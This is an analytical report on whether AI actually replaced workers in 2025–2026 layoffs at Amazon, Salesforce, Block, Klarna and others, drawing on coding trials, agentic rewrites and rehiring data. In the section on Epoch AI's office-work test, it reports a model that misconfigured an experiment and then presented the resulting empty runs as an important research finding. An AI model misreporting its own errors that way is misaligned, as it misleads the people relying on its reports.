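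Amazon's Tracy warehouse now has hundreds of robots that transport goods, sort parcels and move carts. *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish summary of a Business Insider visit, reports that the robots had not made the staff redundant and that more of the work there was monitoring, maintenance and troubleshooting. Mohammed Khan, a senior manager at the site, did not know whether robots would one day take over such work, or even his own job, according to IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026).

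### Labour and political reactions

Some critics of Amazon worry more about working conditions than about mass unemployment. *A Sober Look at Amazon’s Automation Drive* (2025), published in Jacobin, a socialist magazine that supports organised labour, argues that "there is no employment apocalypse coming at Amazon" and predicts more surveillance, stricter discipline and more insecure work. That is compatible with the leaked plan, under which employment would stay flat while each worker handled more goods. But the plan could still hurt people looking for work, because Amazon would create 600,000 fewer jobs in the places where it would otherwise have expanded.

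Senator Bernie Sanders, the senior minority member of the Senate's labour committee, wrote to Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos a week after the leak. In his *Letter to Bezos* (Sanders, 2025), he asked whether the workers Amazon replaced would receive severance pay, continued health care and a secure retirement. He cited a Morgan Stanley estimate that warehouse robots would save Amazon $2 billion to $4 billion a year from 2027, and warned that Walmart and UPS could copy its approach.

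The leaked plan mainly concerned people Amazon would never hire, although Sanders wrote of "many hundreds of thousands of workers you will be replacing". Neither severance pay nor a commitment to retrain existing staff would help people who were never hired, or workers who resigned from Stone Mountain before Amazon removed their posts. A policy to protect both groups would have to create other jobs or support people who cannot find work, whether or not they ever worked for Amazon.

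## Which companies say AI has replaced their staff, and what happened next?

Salesforce, Block and Klarna have made some of the strongest claims that AI now does work their staff used to do. Salesforce has the best evidence that a particular system took over particular work. Its chief executive seemed to say that it had laid off 4,000 people, but the company denies this. Block laid off about 4,000 people but has not shown that its AI tools were doing their jobs. Klarna shrank mainly by not replacing people who left, and later began recruiting people for customer service again.

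### Salesforce's 4,000 support posts

Salesforce sells software that companies use to manage sales and customer service. In a podcast that was widely covered in September 2025, chief executive Marc Benioff said he had cut his support staff "from 9,000 heads to about 5,000, because I need less heads" (Mitchell, 2025, *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*). He credited Agentforce, Salesforce's own AI agent product, which answers customers' questions on the company's help website. Benioff called Salesforce "customer zero" for Agentforce (ITPro, *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support*), and he had a commercial reason to praise the product.

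Benioff said Agentforce had handled about 1.5 million conversations and people had handled about the same number. That is about 300 for each of the remaining 5,000 staff. At that rate, the AI's share would have taken another 5,000 people, so a cut of 4,000 is at least plausible. But this holds only if the AI's conversations were as difficult as the ones people handled. An AI agent probably gets more of the easy questions, such as where to find a setting, while a person may spend days on a fault in a customer's system.

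The same problem affects the figures on quality. Salesforce later put the total at 2.6 million conversations and said that Agentforce resolved 63% of customers' questions and that its satisfaction scores roughly matched those of human agents. Customers with easy questions are easier to satisfy, so similar scores do not show that the AI would do as well as humans on harder cases.

The savings also look small for such a large staff reduction. Benioff told Fortune (2025) in July 2025 that support costs had fallen 17%, and in September he described a 44% reduction in support staff. Some of the reduction may have come after July, and running the AI costs money. Salesforce may also have moved people to other departments, which would lower the support budget without saving the company their salaries.

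Salesforce soon gave a milder account than Benioff's, saying it was receiving fewer support cases and no longer needed to "actively backfill support engineer roles", according to TechRadar's *Salesforce CEO says it cut 4,000 support jobs*. It had also moved hundreds of employees into professional services, sales and customer success. In February 2026, a spokesperson said the company "did not lay off 4,000 employees" and "did not replace 4,000 roles with AI", according to *Salesforce disputes reports it cut 4,000 roles over AI* (Bacudo, 2026). The spokesperson said the restructuring had included redeployment, unfilled vacancies and attrition.

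Salesforce may be right that it laid nobody off, but its denial that AI replaced staff is hard to reconcile with its earlier statement. If Salesforce leaves support engineers' posts empty because Agentforce answers the questions they used to answer, then AI has replaced those posts even if nobody was dismissed.

None of these statements includes the number of people Salesforce dismissed. If "hundreds" of redeployed staff means at most 999, at least 3,000 others, a third of the original 9,000, left the support department, apparently within about a year. If we assume that 15% of the staff resigned or retired in that time, that would account for 1,350 people and leave about 1,650 unexplained. Salesforce may have dismissed them or redeployed more people than it said, or Benioff may have included outside contractors in his 9,000. Any of these explanations is compatible with the company's denial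 that it laid off 4,000 people.

In *Is Salesforce Layoff-Proofing Its Employees?*, Semjonova estimates that the company laid off 4,000 to 5,000 people in 2025 but notes that it redeployed some of them. The 5,000 Salesforce cuts in IEEE ComSoc's list probably include many of the same jobs. A layoff count based on Benioff's remark alone will therefore include some people who still work at Salesforce.

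One redeployed support engineer moved to a team that negotiates contract renewals and had to learn about pricing and revenue targets, according to an account by Salesforce. Others began checking the quality of the AI's answers or helping customers install it. Salesforce presents these moves as a success and quotes only people who were happy with them, so its account doesn't show what usually happened to support staff.

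Salesforce's total workforce grew from more than 76,400 in January 2025 (Outlook Business, *AI Agents Replaced 4,000 Customer Support Jobs at Salesforce*) to roughly 80,000 in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round*). Much of the increase probably came from Informatica, a data management company with about 5,000 staff that Salesforce bought in November 2025. Salesforce was also adding thousands of jobs in sales and professional services. Fortune (2025) reports that Benioff said in July 2025 that engineering hiring was largely on pause and that Salesforce had filled 51% of its first-quarter vacancies internally.

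Salesforce continued to make smaller cuts in 2026. *Salesforce lays off more employees in new round of cuts* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the June round affected the team behind Agentforce. Many of the 133 posts cut in August were in engineering, and the notices to state officials did not mention AI. *To Say I'm Gutted Is An Understatement* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports another round in November, whose size Salesforce had not disclosed. The cuts to engineering and the Agentforce team are hard to explain as AI replacing routine support work.

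Critics claimed in early 2026 that Agentforce had proved unreliable and that Salesforce was having second thoughts. In one example they cited, a home security company's agent sometimes failed to send the satisfaction survey that was supposed to follow every conversation. Salesforce and the security company replaced that step with a fixed rule that sends the survey automatically. Salesforce called this a standard design choice and denied that reliability problems had made it reconsider its staffing. The failure is a reason to doubt that the agent can run a whole process unsupervised, but it does not show that Salesforce needed its own support staff back.

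### Block and the case for overstaffing

Block, the owner of the payment services Square and Cash App, announced on 26 February 2026 that it would cut its staff from more than 10,000 to fewer than 6,000. "Intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company," co-founder Jack Dorsey wrote to shareholders (Kurtenbach, 2026).

The main tool was goose, an AI agent that Block built on large language models. It can draft emails, automate workflows and help programmers write code. In *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026), Amrita Ahuja, the chief financial officer and chief operating officer, said staff had used goose for about 18 months. She said each engineer's productivity had risen 40% since September 2025, and that a team had built a lending-risk model in a fraction of the three months such work used to take.

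Even if the 40% productivity figure is right, the gain is too small to explain the layoffs. A team whose members each produce 40% more can do the same work with 29% fewer people, because 1 divided by 1.4 is 0.71. Block cut more than 40% of its staff while planning to grow. The productivity figure covered only engineers, and Ahuja gave no comparable figure for the rest of the company. Block must therefore have cut some of the jobs for other reasons, or because managers expected the tools to improve.

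The rival explanation is that Block had too many employees. The Decoder reports that Block's workforce more than tripled, from 3,900 in December 2019 to 12,500 in December 2022. In November 2023, Block set a limit of 12,000 employees, and it spent 2024 merging duplicate teams and pushing out weak performers. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) reports that the February layoffs followed a series of job cuts, often tied to annual reviews, and that the company's share price had lagged. The technology writer Malik (2026) called AI "a convenient narrative that masks a deeper problem" of inefficiency and overhiring.

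Dorsey acknowledged on X that Block had "over-hired during covid" because he had built separate organisations for Square and Cash App, according to Fox Business' *Jack Dorsey cuts nearly half of Block workforce amid major AI overhaul*. But he said the company had corrected this in mid-2024, and that his critics were ignoring how much more complicated Block had become since it moved into lending and banking.

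Ahuja answered the charge with figures for gross profit per employee. This was about $500,000 in 2019 and stayed near that level while Block was hiring quickly. It rose to about $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and Block's targets implied about $2 million in 2026. The 2026 figure is not evidence about AI, because Block would reach nearly $2 million whether software had replaced the dismissed staff or they had never been needed. Cutting the workforce from 10,000 to 6,000 raises gross profit per employee by two-thirds, and the planned 18% growth in gross profit accounts for the rest of the increase.

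The earlier increase is more informative, but it overlaps with Block's efforts to remove duplicate teams. Employees also started using goose only around September 2024, so the tool can explain little of that year's improvement.

Ahuja's numbers weaken the idea that Block was simply returning to its pre-pandemic size. By November 2026, Block expected $12.63 billion in gross profit for the year. At its 2019 ratio of gross profit to employees, that would take about 25,000 people, but Block was planning for fewer than 6,000. Pandemic overhiring alone does not explain such a small workforce, but AI is not necessarily the other reason, because a company can lend more money without hiring in proportion.

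On 7 February, *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) reported that up to a tenth of Block's employees might lose their jobs. Less than three weeks later, the figure was above 40%. That was too little time for AI tools to improve enough to explain the increase, or for Block to discover 3,000 surplus hires. Ahuja called the decision the result of "a two-year journey", so managers may already have been planning the larger cut when the smaller one became public.

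Dorsey explained the number in a podcast that Fortune (2026) covered in April. He and other executives had asked how few people they would need to keep the service running, satisfy regulators and meet their promises to investors if they were building the company from scratch with the latest AI tools. That is closer to an anticipatory cut than to substitution, because they were estimating how many people a redesigned company would need rather than counting the jobs goose had already taken over.

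Dorsey's later explanation put more weight on management. *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026), a Spanish news report published by Qué! in December, said he had blamed a chain of command that slowed the flow of information and wanted a company with fewer bosses. He had made part of this point in February, when he wrote of pairing AI tools with "smaller and flatter teams". But the later explanation makes Block's account more like Amazon's than the first headlines suggested.

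### Block after the layoffs

Dorsey said in August 2026 that Block was developing and releasing products faster, according to *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (Adams, 2026). Block has also done well financially since the cuts, with third-quarter gross profit up 22% from a year earlier and adjusted operating income up 92% to $923 million. *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) attributes the rise in operating income almost entirely to Cash App's lending business, where new consumer loans grew 40% to $19 billion.

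That probably understates the effect of the layoffs. Block expected them to save $800 million to $900 million a year, or about $200 million to $225 million a quarter. Operating income was about $440 million higher than a year earlier, so if the savings had taken full effect, they could account for roughly half of the increase. Block cut its payroll without an immediate fall in business, but it is unclear from the results whether AI, fewer layers of management or ordinary overstaffing made that possible. 24/7 Wall St. also reports rising loan losses, which may be unrelated to the smaller workforce, but problems in risk control can take years to appear.

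Block cut more jobs in November 2026. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, which relays reporting by Business Insider, says the cuts affected customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content. The message to staff referred to "using better tools to handle routine tasks" but did not mention AI by name. Block did not disclose how many people were affected.

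That message comes closer than Dorsey's February letter to describing AI replacing staff, since it refers to particular departments and routine tasks. The new round is also hard to reconcile with his February argument for making one large cut, which was that "repeated rounds of cuts are destructive to morale". Either the February estimate of how many people Block needed was too high, or the tools had improved enough by November to change it.

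### Klarna's return to human agents

In February 2024, Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, said its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna said this was equivalent to the work of 700 full-time agents.

Klarna's figure of 700 was an estimate of workload, but later accounts often treated it as the number of people who lost their jobs. Salesforce, for example, writes that Klarna replaced 700 customer service employees in 2023 and was hiring people again less than a year later. But Klarna made the claim in 2024 and returned to recruiting in 2025. It also outsourced much of its customer service, so many of the agents whose work the assistant took over would never have been Klarna employees.

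Klarna's own workforce fell from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later, mainly because it stopped replacing people who left. Chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski gave AI much of the credit. A hiring freeze would have shrunk the company with or without AI, but it is less clear whether Klarna could have kept the freeze going for so long without it. The company was serving its customers with far fewer people, which suggests that software, simpler processes or harder work made up at least part of the difference.

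Siemiatkowski acknowledged in 2025 that Klarna had gone too far in relying on a chatbot to cut costs, according to the Associated Press article *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants* (Bussewitz, 2026). Klarna began recruiting human agents again after finding that some customers needed a person, but it kept the assistant.

### IBM and Atlassian

IBM's claim is smaller and easier to believe. In May 2023, chief executive Arvind Krishna said IBM could replace about 7,800 back-office jobs with AI over five years, partly by leaving vacancies unfilled. Two years later, he told The Wall Street Journal that AI agents had taken over the work of a couple of hundred human resources staff. That is under 3% of the original forecast, although the two figures may not cover the same departments or count unfilled vacancies the same way. Krishna also said IBM's total employment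 had risen because it had hired more programmers and salespeople.

Atlassian, an Australian company that makes project management software, said its job cuts would help pay for AI. It is often listed with Block because both announced large cuts within weeks of each other. Autodesk, which makes design software, was also redirecting investment towards AI when it announced 1,000 job losses, mostly in sales, in January 2026, according to the Irish Times. Both Atlassian and Autodesk could have made their cuts before any AI system did any of the work. To test either company's claim, one would look at how it spent the savings rather than at what its chatbots can do.

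### What counts as a reversal

If companies cut jobs that AI could not do, they should eventually need people again. But a company that hires after a layoff has not necessarily changed its view of AI.

| What the employer does | What it suggests about the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Takes back people it dismissed | The AI could not do enough of the work | Workers in the "AI boomerang" |
| Fills the old post with someone cheaper, often abroad | People still do the work, and AI may have done little of it | Forrester's forecast |
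| Hires for the same work but keeps the AI | The AI does part of the work | Klarna |
| Opens different jobs | The AI may still be doing the old work | Salesforce's new sales posts |

Salesforce was still recruiting salespeople in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and some of them may once have worked in support. This is not evidence that Agentforce failed, because sales and support are different jobs.

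Ford's case is also ambiguous. Bussewitz reports that Ford said in June 2026 it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI tools for quality control fell short of expectations. Those it promoted had never left, and Ford still credited AI with part of its improvement in quality. The case is good evidence that Ford needed experienced engineers to work alongside the tools, but it doesn't show that Ford dismissed 350 engineers and rehired them.

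Bussewitz's interviewees gave some reasons why companies misjudge what AI can take over. Betsy Summers, an analyst at Forrester, said staff do "invisible work" outside their job descriptions, such as building trust within a team. Brooks Holtom, a professor of management at Georgetown University, said companies often automate work without first studying how it gets done. A manager who reads only the written procedure may conclude that software can follow it, then discover after the layoffs that employees had been handling cases the procedure didn't cover.

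### How often companies rehire

Payroll records suggest that few people return to the employer that laid them off. In November 2025, the workforce analytics company Visier reported that about 5% of the laid-off workers in its data had gone back. The data covered 142 companies and layoffs of every kind, so the rate for AI-attributed layoffs could be higher. The 5% figure also excludes jobs that employers refilled with someone else.

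Surveys produce much larger numbers. Careerminds, which helps employers handle layoffs, surveyed about 600 human resources professionals in February 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that about 52% of respondents had rehired for posts they had eliminated within the previous six months or so, and about a third had lost critical skills through AI-driven layoffs.

Both results can be true because the survey counts employers and the payroll data count people. If 100 employers each laid off 100 people and 52 of them later rehired five each, more than half of the employers would have rehired, but only 260 of the 10,000 workers, or 2.6%, would have their jobs back.

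International Business Times' *Businesses Are Learning the Cost of Rehiring AI-Driven Layoffs The Hard Way* (2026) reports a survey in which 52% of workers in the United States and Britain said they had encountered "AI rebounding", meaning the return of employees whom AI had displaced. This figure is not a rehiring rate, because many workers can encounter the same rehire. If a company of 1,000 takes back one person, the other 999 could all truthfully say they had encountered it.

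Hiring managers in finance, marketing, law and health care told the recruitment firm Robert Half that they had hired people for the same or similar work after AI-linked cuts. They said the jobs needed human oversight or skills such as managing relationships. Robert Half earns money by placing workers, so it benefits if employers believe they cut too deeply. Still, the managers' reasons are plausible and fit what happened at Klarna.

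### Regret and the forecast of quiet rehiring

Forrester has made the best-known forecast of reversals. It found that 55% of employers regretted laying off workers for AI, and predicted that companies would quietly reverse half of all AI-attributed layoffs (Stan, 2026, *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*). It expected the jobs to return abroad or at much lower pay.

Regret is weak evidence for the prediction, because an employer may regret losing a few experienced people, or damaging morale, without wanting to restore the posts. The 55% is also a share of employers, so even if all of them reversed some of their layoffs, the share of jobs that will come back would still be unknown.

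Forrester published the prediction in autumn 2025, in its outlook for 2026, and the evidence since then neither confirms nor refutes it. Visier's low figure is not enough to refute it, because a company that dismisses an American and hires someone in India for the same work has not rehired anyone. In late October 2026, Bussewitz said it was still hard to know how often companies reverse the cuts. Companies have little reason to publicise reversals, and Lucy Beaumont of SHL, which develops employment tests, pointed out that shareholders may have liked the original cuts.

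Sources also differ on pay. Beaumont said workers willing to return were asking for more money, whereas Forrester expected employers to pay less. Both could be right if a small group with knowledge the company needs negotiates raises, while most of the refilled jobs go to lower-paid workers elsewhere.

To test Forrester's forecast, researchers would need to track individual jobs and record whether the employer filled each one again, where, and at what salary. If a job reappeared abroad within a few months, that would also cast doubt on the company's claim that AI had replaced the worker. The company would have saved money by moving the job to a cheaper country, and AI might have had little to do with the layoff.

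## Could AI do the work when the jobs were cut?

When Microsoft began its 2025 layoffs, AI could speed up some programming and answer many routine customer questions, but no trial had shown it doing an engineer's whole job. By late 2026, small teams using AI agents had finished software projects that they estimated would once have taken years of labour. Even then, AI working alone fell short of one research group's standards for ordinary office work. AI can only have replaced someone if it could do the work at the time, so a success in 2026 is weak evidence about a layoff in May 2025.

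### Coding trials up to mid-2025

The largest early test took place at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company gave a random subset of its developers access to GitHub Copilot, which then suggested code as the developer typed. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined the results for 4,867 developers and found that the tool raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be between about 6% and 46%.

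The companies designed and ran the experiments, and the researchers analysed the data, according to MIT Sloan. Microsoft owns GitHub and so had an interest in a good result, but developers were selected at random, which makes it unlikely that the gain came only from enthusiasts choosing to use the tool. The experiments took place before the 2025 layoffs, and the other developers got access after the experiments, so Microsoft had probably had this gain for some time by May 2025. The gain could still have had a delayed effect, but it doesn't explain why the layoffs came when they did.

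A trial at Google produced a similar result. For *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues asked 96 engineers to complete one complex task, with or without three AI features available in summer 2024. AI cut the time by about 21%, equivalent to 27% more output per hour, though the margin of error was again wide.

By contrast, a trial by the research organisation METR found that experienced developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The trial ran from February to June 2025, when Microsoft announced its first two rounds of layoffs. The 16 developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They supplied 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could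 use AI on each.

The two results are compatible. Someone who has worked on a large program for five years may spend more time explaining a task to an AI tool and correcting its answer than the tool saves, while a newer employee may gain a lot. METR's trial had only 16 developers, so it is a poor guide to the average engineer at Microsoft or Amazon. But its result makes it hard to believe that AI tools could already take over the work of experienced engineers on complicated software.

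The developers in METR's trial also misjudged the effect. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20%. If managers in early 2025 relied on their engineers' estimates of time saved, they could easily have concluded that they needed fewer people when the opposite was true. Nadella's estimate of how much code AI wrote was no better a guide, because it did not measure time saved.

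### METR's later results

METR began a larger second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Both margins of error include the possibility of no effect. For the returning developers, the range runs from a 38% decrease in time to a 9% increase.

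These estimates are probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore tended to miss the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged people from joining for reasons unrelated to AI.

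Timing the work had also become harder, because developers often did something else while an AI agent worked. METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

In a survey METR published in May 2026, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. Their median estimate of the current increase in speed was higher, at three times. METR (2026) gave reasons to doubt the size of these numbers. Its own staff, who knew that people tend to overestimate the benefit, gave lower estimates than any other group. The 1.3 estimate also relies on respondents' memory of a month when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown, though in different people. The upward trend is easier to believe than the exact figures because it fits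 both the second trial and developers' behavior during it.

### Three software projects from 2026

Companies have since described much larger savings on particular projects. The best-documented example is the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code and includes tools for developers. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains how AI agents converted 535,496 lines of code in 11 days in May 2026.

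Sumner and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, spent about three hours working out how patterns in one language should translate into the other. Sumner tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. For each piece of work, one copy of Claude wrote the code and at least two others looked for faults. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the reasoning behind them. At the peak, about 64 copies worked at once. They first got the code to compile, then fixed it until it passed Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks.

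Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the output and correcting the process. Early on, for example, the agents interfered with one another's unsaved changes, so he restricted the commands they could use. The programmer Willison (2026) called the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed, and the team later did 11 rounds of security review.

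Sumner estimated that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the job by hand. His 11 days are about a hundredth of that working time, but the AI use would have cost around $165,000 at list prices. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, three would cost $600,000, so the saving in money was roughly three-quarters, smaller than the saving in time. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he had a reason to present the result favourably. He also used an Anthropic model before its release, when most companies did not have access to it.

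GitHub's project was larger and slower. It rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent in Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines of code in about 14.5 weeks while continuing to release new versions, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). The team divided the work into 128 sets of changes and used both automated tests and human review. Each set averaged more than 6,000 lines, so the team probably relied on the tests for much of the checking.

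Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that headlines credited the rewrite to one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. But Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, reports that the engineer drove most of the work with a team behind him, and that he thought it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. Any comparison with the old method should include the work of the colleagues who reviewed and tested the code.

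Amazon's example is the most relevant to its layoffs. In his 2026 letter to shareholders, Jassy wrote that six "very skilled engineers" used Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, to build Mantle in 76 days. Mantle now runs AI models for customers of the company's Bedrock service. He said such a project might normally take 40 people about a year. By that estimate, the project took about 1.25 years of labour instead of 40, a 32-fold difference. Kiro came out in July 2025, so the engineers probably did the work within a few months of the October and January layoffs.

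AI may not account for the whole difference. Six excellent engineers starting from scratch, with no existing customers to support, can work much faster than 40 people who must coordinate with one another. The figure of 40 is also Jassy's own estimate, and Amazon sells Kiro.

### What these projects leave out

Companies publicise projects that went well. Outsiders don't know how many similar attempts they abandoned, so the three cases can't show how much time AI saves on average. If a company spends 5% of its engineering time on rewrites, it would save only that 5% even if AI did all of them without taking up any engineers' time.

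Rewrites also suit AI unusually well because the old program already defines what the new one should do. Bun's tests did not depend on the language the program was written in, so agents could find out within minutes whether they had succeeded. Engineers have no such test for deciding which features customers need.

These projects also did not necessarily replace anyone. Software companies long avoided rewrites. In a 2000 essay quoted by Engineer's Codex, the programmer Joel Spolsky called a rewrite "the single worst strategic mistake" a software company could make. Sumner wrote that his team would never have done the job by hand, and Toub (2026) wrote in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". In both cases AI did work that people would not otherwise have done. At most, Mantle may have spared Amazon from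 hiring or reassigning another 34 engineers.

### A test on ordinary office work

The research group Epoch AI tried to avoid cherry-picking successes by testing AI on its staff's regular work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each of six models had its own workspace, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

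In October 2026, the two best models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this does not mean AI could do 65% of the job. The models may have met the easier criteria, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of their work. In one experiment, a model set the length limit for answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. The model then reported these failures as an important finding about the AI systems it was studying, and a reader who didn't already understand the experiment might have believed it.

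The overall result was the same in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, although the best, Claude Fable 5.2, now averaged 82%. On the task of analysing a data centre, two models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor.

This is strong evidence that AI could not replace a whole researcher, but weaker evidence that it could not save smaller amounts of labour. The models had to finish each task alone, whereas a company can cut jobs when AI does part of everyone's work and people correct it. Epoch had also dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because AI could usually do it at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. Epoch is one small research group, and much corporate work may be more routine than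 what its staff do.

The Remote Labor Index, released in October 2025, provides a broader comparison, using paid freelance projects such as architectural drawing, video editing and data analysis. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. At release, the best system passed on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, partly with the help of better software around the model. Its work was still worse than the professional's on about five projects in six.

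### Customer support

The evidence that AI could do the work in early 2025 is stronger for customer support than for engineering. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents as their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. Less experienced agents gained the most, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

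With a 15% gain in productivity, a company could handle the same number of issues with 13% fewer agents. But a person still read and sent every reply, so the result does not show that AI could deal with customers alone.

Company figures on fully automated support, such as Klarna's two-thirds of chats and Salesforce's 63% of questions, are more recent but less reliable, because neither company randomly assigned customers to a person or an AI system. If the AI got the easier questions, its share of the work was also smaller than these figures suggest. Suppose AI handles 67 of every 100 chats, each of which would have taken a person five minutes, and the other 33 take 20 minutes each. AI has then taken over only about a third of the agents' time.

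A third is still a large saving, and Klarna reported its figure more than a year before Microsoft's May 2025 round. By then, AI could plausibly have replaced some support staff, though Klarna's later return to human agents suggests it could not replace them all.

### From productivity to headcount

Suppose 100 engineers do all the work a company wants, and AI raises each engineer's output by 25%. The company now needs 80 engineers (100 ÷ 1.25) to do the same work. The claim that a 25% gain means 20% fewer workers comes from this calculation, which assumes that the company wants no more software than before.

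| Growth in the amount of work wanted | Engineers needed |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| 10% | 88 |
| 25% | 100 |
| 40% | 112 |

The amount of software companies want may well grow, because each piece now costs less. A company that keeps its engineering budget the same would employ the same 100 people and get 25% more work from them. The Bun and GitHub rewrites became worth doing only when the work became cheap. Demand for some other work, such as customer support, is less flexible. Customers don't ask many more questions when answering them costs less, so a similar productivity gain is more likely to reduce jobs in support than in programming.

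Time saved on one task can also have little effect on the whole job. Dubach (2026) puts writing code at 25% to 35% of the work of developing software. If coding takes 30 hours out of every 100 and AI makes it 25% faster, coding time falls by 20%, to 24 hours, and the whole project takes 94. The company could then do the same work with 6% fewer engineers. If colleagues need four more hours to check code that nobody on the team wrote, the saving is only 2%.

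If writing code took no time, the rest of the work would still take 65 to 75 of every 100 hours, so each engineer could produce only 33% to 54% more. For larger gains, AI also has to plan, test and review. The agents at Bun did this, but the code-completion tools of a few years earlier did not.

The trials partly allow for this. Cui and colleagues counted finished tasks, so any delay that kept a developer from finishing would have lowered the 26% increase they found. But they could not show whether the company needed the additional tasks, or whether the finished work then waited for another department.

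The link between time saved and jobs cut is even weaker in small teams. A 20% saving frees one post in a team of five, but only 0.6 of a post in a team of three. Unless the company merges the smaller team with another, its manager may take on more work instead of cutting a post.

### How plausible substitution was at each date

Microsoft laid off 6.7% of its workforce in 2025, so the remaining employees would each have had to produce 7.2% more to keep total output unchanged. Amazon cut 30,000 office jobs, 8.6% of its corporate workforce, which would require a 9.4% gain. Both figures are smaller than the average gains in the early coding and support trials. AI could therefore have made the cuts easier to absorb, even though it could not do the whole job of the people who were laid off.

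But those trials covered only programmers and support agents, while the layoffs also hit product managers, recruiters, salespeople and game designers. Both companies were growing, so they probably had more work to do, and METR's first trial casts doubt on whether AI helped experienced engineers in early 2025. At the time, AI could plausibly have replaced people doing routine customer support and some simple programming, but it is unlikely to be the main reason hundreds of engineers in Washington state lost their jobs.

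For Amazon, the date of the decision matters more than the date people left. If Amazon had planned most of the January 2026 cuts by October, as seems likely, its managers could not have based them on tools that arrived over the winter. They may have seen early results from Kiro, and a project like Mantle could have persuaded them to make anticipatory cuts, expecting that much smaller teams would soon be enough.

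By the middle of 2026, AI tools were capable enough to have replaced some engineers, especially on well-defined work that automated tests could check. Sumner finished the Bun rewrite less than two months before Microsoft's July 2026 layoffs. Coleman's statement that AI was not replacing the eliminated roles could still be true, but that now depends on how Microsoft reassigned the work, not on whether AI could do it.

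## How much do overhiring and the cost of data centres explain?

Overhiring explains much of the wave of technology layoffs in late 2022 and 2023, but less of the cuts in 2025 and 2026, because by then revenue had grown much faster than staff. The cost of data centres better explains some of the later cuts, especially at Meta, which told employees that layoffs would help offset its other investments. Layoffs save far too little to pay for the data centres, but they can limit the damage to profits.

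### Headcount and revenue since 2019

The figures in the table come from the companies' annual reports, with staff in thousands and revenue in billions of dollars. Microsoft's financial years end in June. Salesforce's figures are for the years ending in January 2020, 2023 and 2025, all before it bought Informatica.

| Company | Staff 2019 | Staff 2022 | Staff 2025 | Revenue 2019 | Revenue 2022 | Revenue 2025 |
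|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 798 | 1,541 | 1,576 | 281 | 514 | 717 |
| Microsoft | 144 | 221 | 228 | 126 | 198 | 282 |
| Meta | 45 | 86 | 79 | 71 | 117 | 201 |
| Alphabet | 119 | 190 | 191 | 162 | 283 | 403 |
| Salesforce | 49 | 79 | 76 | 17 | 31 | 38 |

Between 2019 and 2022, Meta's staff grew 92% and its revenue 65%. In 2022 alone, its staff grew 20% while its revenue fell 1%. Amazon's staff also grew faster than its revenue (93% against 83%), but most of them work in warehouses, so the total is a poor measure of growth in its office staff.

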